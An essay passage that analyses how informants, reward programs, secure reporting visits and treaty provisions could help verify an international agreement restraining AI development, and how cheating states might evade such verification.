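Several Rewards for Justice offers concern foreign governments. VOA's *Large Reward for Information on North Korea's Illegal Activities* describes a reward of up to $5 million for information that disrupts the financing of North Korea, including its weapons programs. Iran Watch's *Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Financial Network* (2026) describes a reward of up to $15 million for information that disrupts the finances of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The program also offers up to $10 million for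 identifying or locating people who interfere in American elections for a foreign government, according to HSToday's *Rewards for Justice Offers Up to $10M for Information on Foreign Interference*.

The offer most relevant to AI concerns a supply chain. The U.S. Department of State's *Reward Offer for Information Disrupting Chinese Nationals Supplying Technology* (2025) announced rewards of up to $15 million for information about four people. The department said that one of them and her associates had used front companies in China since 2007 to buy American electronics for organisations that supply Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A shipping clerk or banker in a third country might have such information, and would be in less danger than an engineer inside an Iranian laboratory. A similar offer for information about smuggled AI chips could also reach people outside the cheating state.

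These payments come from a government budget, so they don't depend on a fine, and the target state can't veto them. But a verifier would need to know whether such rewards expose secret weapons programs, and the amounts offered and paid provide little evidence either way.

A purely national program would also cause trouble between the parties to a restraint agreement. If Washington offered Chinese engineers $15 million to reveal secret AI work, Beijing could make the same offer to American engineers, and each government would probably treat any of its own citizens who accepted as spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying informants "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A joint fund that paid the same awards to citizens of every member would be easier to defend, because each government would have agreed to it.

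### What the AI treaty proposals offer

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation in good faith, along with any relatives and close associates at risk. Members would have to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transport, and maintain confidential reporting channels that accept anonymous reports. Retaliation against an informant would itself violate the treaty.

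According to the commentary, the nuclear treaty and its inspection system give informants no such protection, but there are precedents for asylum. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 American law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

The article promises "incentives" but has no clause for paying anyone. According to commentary elsewhere, states could offer informants money, so the draft allows rewards but doesn't require them. The alternative text in *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, from If Anyone Builds It, also mentions incentives without providing for payment.

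The draft also leaves unclear whether an engineer who reports banned research would be pardoned for taking part in it or could go to prison. It would forbid members to prosecute or imprison someone in retaliation for reporting, but another article requires them to punish banned research. Adding a sentence that grants immunity for the work as well as the report would settle the question.

A more serious flaw is that the draft might expose informants. It requires its technical body, which acts as the verifier, to protect informants' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the report could go straight to Beijing. Even if the report left out the engineer's name, its details might reveal who wrote it. The treaty would need to exempt informants' reports from the sharing rule, at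 least until inspectors had reached the site. The alternative version of Article X does not include the sharing rule.

Interviews raise a similar concern. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and the draft treaty also allows this. Oversight could reassure governments that inspectors won't steal secrets, but few engineers would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety. It also calls for reporting channels that can withstand "intense state surveillance", and estimates that whistleblower programs would be feasible in less than a year, which seems optimistic for a channel inside a police state.

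Baker and colleagues explain why such a channel is hard to build. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing don't help someone who is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has compromised. They propose regular visits in person instead:

1. The state sends relevant employees to a building that the verifier has secured, perhaps close to their workplace. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation doesn't give an informant away.
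2. Each employee privately reads the state's declarations about his or her own work on a computer. Representatives of the state and the verifier supervise, but neither can see the screen.
3. The verifier takes a digital fingerprint of the files. This shows whether the employee has read the same declarations that the state made elsewhere, without revealing their contents.
4. The employee can report a mismatch or other signs of a violation, within limits that both sides have agreed. The employee can't hand over models, data or code.

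This would let people report something useful while revealing few other secrets. It would also give innocent employees a reason to be in the building, so a visit wouldn't look like treason.

The state could send impostors or leave people off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against research papers and social media, testing whether visitors know what their jobs require, and comparing the number of staff with the numbers on similar projects. Including everyone would be impractical, since companies such as the chip maker TSMC have around 100,000 employees. But some groups are small. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. A state might need these researchers to defeat monitoring devices, so the verifier could offer many of them private meetings.

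Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rely much more on hardware than on informants. They argue that one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computing work without its cooperation. They mainly propose installing special monitoring devices in data centers and building a data center that both sides can inspect. They estimate that this could make rules on data center computing verifiable after about five years of serious effort, but not today.

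Hardware monitoring would reduce the need for informants at data centers where members install the devices. It would help less with finding hidden data centers, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Insiders would therefore matter most before the monitoring devices are ready and, after that, at sites without them.

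### If the state breaks these promises too

A state willing to cheat on an AI treaty may also be willing to jail an informant, so a promise of protection may do little to protect informants by itself. Promises are most likely to help when other countries can see whether the state keeps them. For example, a verifier will know at once if nobody arrives for a scheduled visit, whereas outsiders may never learn why a laboratory demoted an engineer.

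Blocking the visits would be a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a more serious violation. The strength of that sign depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a covert project, and that a cheating state would refuse visits 60 percent of the time. If an honest state would refuse only 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a covert project to 57 percent. If honest states often object on grounds of security or national pride, and refuse 30 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance to only 18 percent.

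South Korea's refusals in 2002 and 2003 were weak evidence because the visits inspectors had requested were voluntary, so an honest government could also have refused. A restraint agreement should make visits routine and compulsory from the start, and settle legitimate objections before anyone is under suspicion.

The verifier could also choose the visitors. Suppose a state lists 1,000 relevant employees and the verifier picks 100 at random each month. If 20 of the 1,000 know about a covert project, the verifier has an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of them in the first month. The state would then have to send a substitute, cancel the visit or trust that person to lie.

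**Small, loyal teams** are much harder to reach. The state could recruit people who never appeared on the list, tell each of them very little, and question them after every meeting with the verifier. De Klerk said that only some ministers knew of South Africa's program, on a "need-to-know" basis. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known AI models with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. A secret group could do similar research without a large building or many suppliers. AI agents could shrink the group further.

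Anonymity also weakens as the team gets smaller. If inspectors arrive at a hidden site the day after 100 employees visited the verifier, and only five of those employees knew about the site, the police have five suspects. The verifier could wait, or inspect several innocent sites at the same time, but waiting gives the project time to finish. A small team's members may therefore need to leave the country before the verifier acts on their report.

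**Planted reports** are another danger. A rival government could send a false informant to get inspectors into a military laboratory, or report so many invented violations that a real one goes unnoticed. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so each false alarm uses up part of the allowance. A cheating state might also plant weak reports about itself to discredit later ones.

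These tricks make honest reports less useful. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a state has a hidden project, and the verifier is ten times as likely to receive a certain kind of report if the project exists as if it doesn't. Such a report raises the chance to about 34 percent, which is enough to justify an inspection. If planted reports are so common that the verifier is only twice as likely to receive that kind of report when the project is real, the chance rises to only about 10 percent.

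Governments could cause crises by acting on such reports too quickly. The draft permits members to use cyberattacks or military force on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It describes force as a last resort except in emergencies, and the Executive Council reviews the action but does not have to approve it first. The Curveball case suggests that a government could find a single informant's frightening claims credible enough. A 34 percent chance of a hidden project might justify a search within a day, but it would be a poor reason to bomb a data center in a country with nuclear weapons.

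The draft does include slower steps. An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto a search of its own territory. The alternative version needs only a majority, but if the council had the same two members, both would still have to agree.

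By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. An AI agreement could also deny the accused state a vote on whether an inspection goes ahead. Vetoing an inspection would still reveal something, but it would leave the other side to choose between doing nothing and acting on an unconfirmed report. To make force less likely, the treaty could also state that an informant's word alone is never credible evidence for a Protective Action, the draft's term for such measures.

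### A company inside a state project

Many covert projects might be neither purely private nor purely state-run. A private developer could do the work while its government supplied money, classified the results and told prosecutors not to pursue the company. The company would then have little to fear from the law at home, and its staff could not get a useful pardon there.

But the company would probably still have foreign assets, customers, suppliers and employees. Other members could threaten to seize those assets and ban its products, and offer to waive both penalties if it confessed. Suppose the secret contract is worth $30 billion, and exposure would end it and cost the company another $80 billion abroad. The company does better to refuse the contract if the chance of exposure is above about 27 percent. The formula for a confessing state gives the same threshold for confessing, provided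 that leniency covers all the company's foreign losses. Retaliation at home would raise the threshold for confessing, to about 64 percent if its own government would take $40 billion from it for talking.

Individuals could use the same gap between jurisdictions. A foreign engineer can go home, and an executive who travels may fear arrest abroad. Scher proposes that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their company is doing no banned research. He concedes that this would not stop a highly competent cheat. But if signing a false statement were a crime in every member country, anyone who signed one would have reason to want a pardon that their own government could not provide.

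The most promising time to report may be before the government joins the project, although a report to the national tip office might prompt officials to take over the project. The draft treaty would require national reporting channels to work with the international one. It could also require each national office to forward every report to the verifier within a day, with the informant's name removed. The verifier could check compliance by submitting test reports of its own, much as Melman wanted inspectors to send themselves letters. A government that held back a report would then risk exposing itself.

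Leaders could also make it harder to demand silence later. Scher suggests that they publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it, and encourage people to report it. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. This would not bind a determined government, but an engineer accused of treason could at least cite the declaration in their defence.

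If a state's leaders really don't know about the project, the state can act as the authority above the offender, and the ordinary schemes for companies can work. A restraint agreement could encourage this by treating a state as compliant if it reports a company or laboratory soon after discovering a violation, stops the work and lets inspectors in. South Korea said its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge, and any state that got caught would be tempted to say the same. The exemption should therefore apply only to reports that arrive before the verifier has asked about the project, and not to a state that has already refused a visit to the site.
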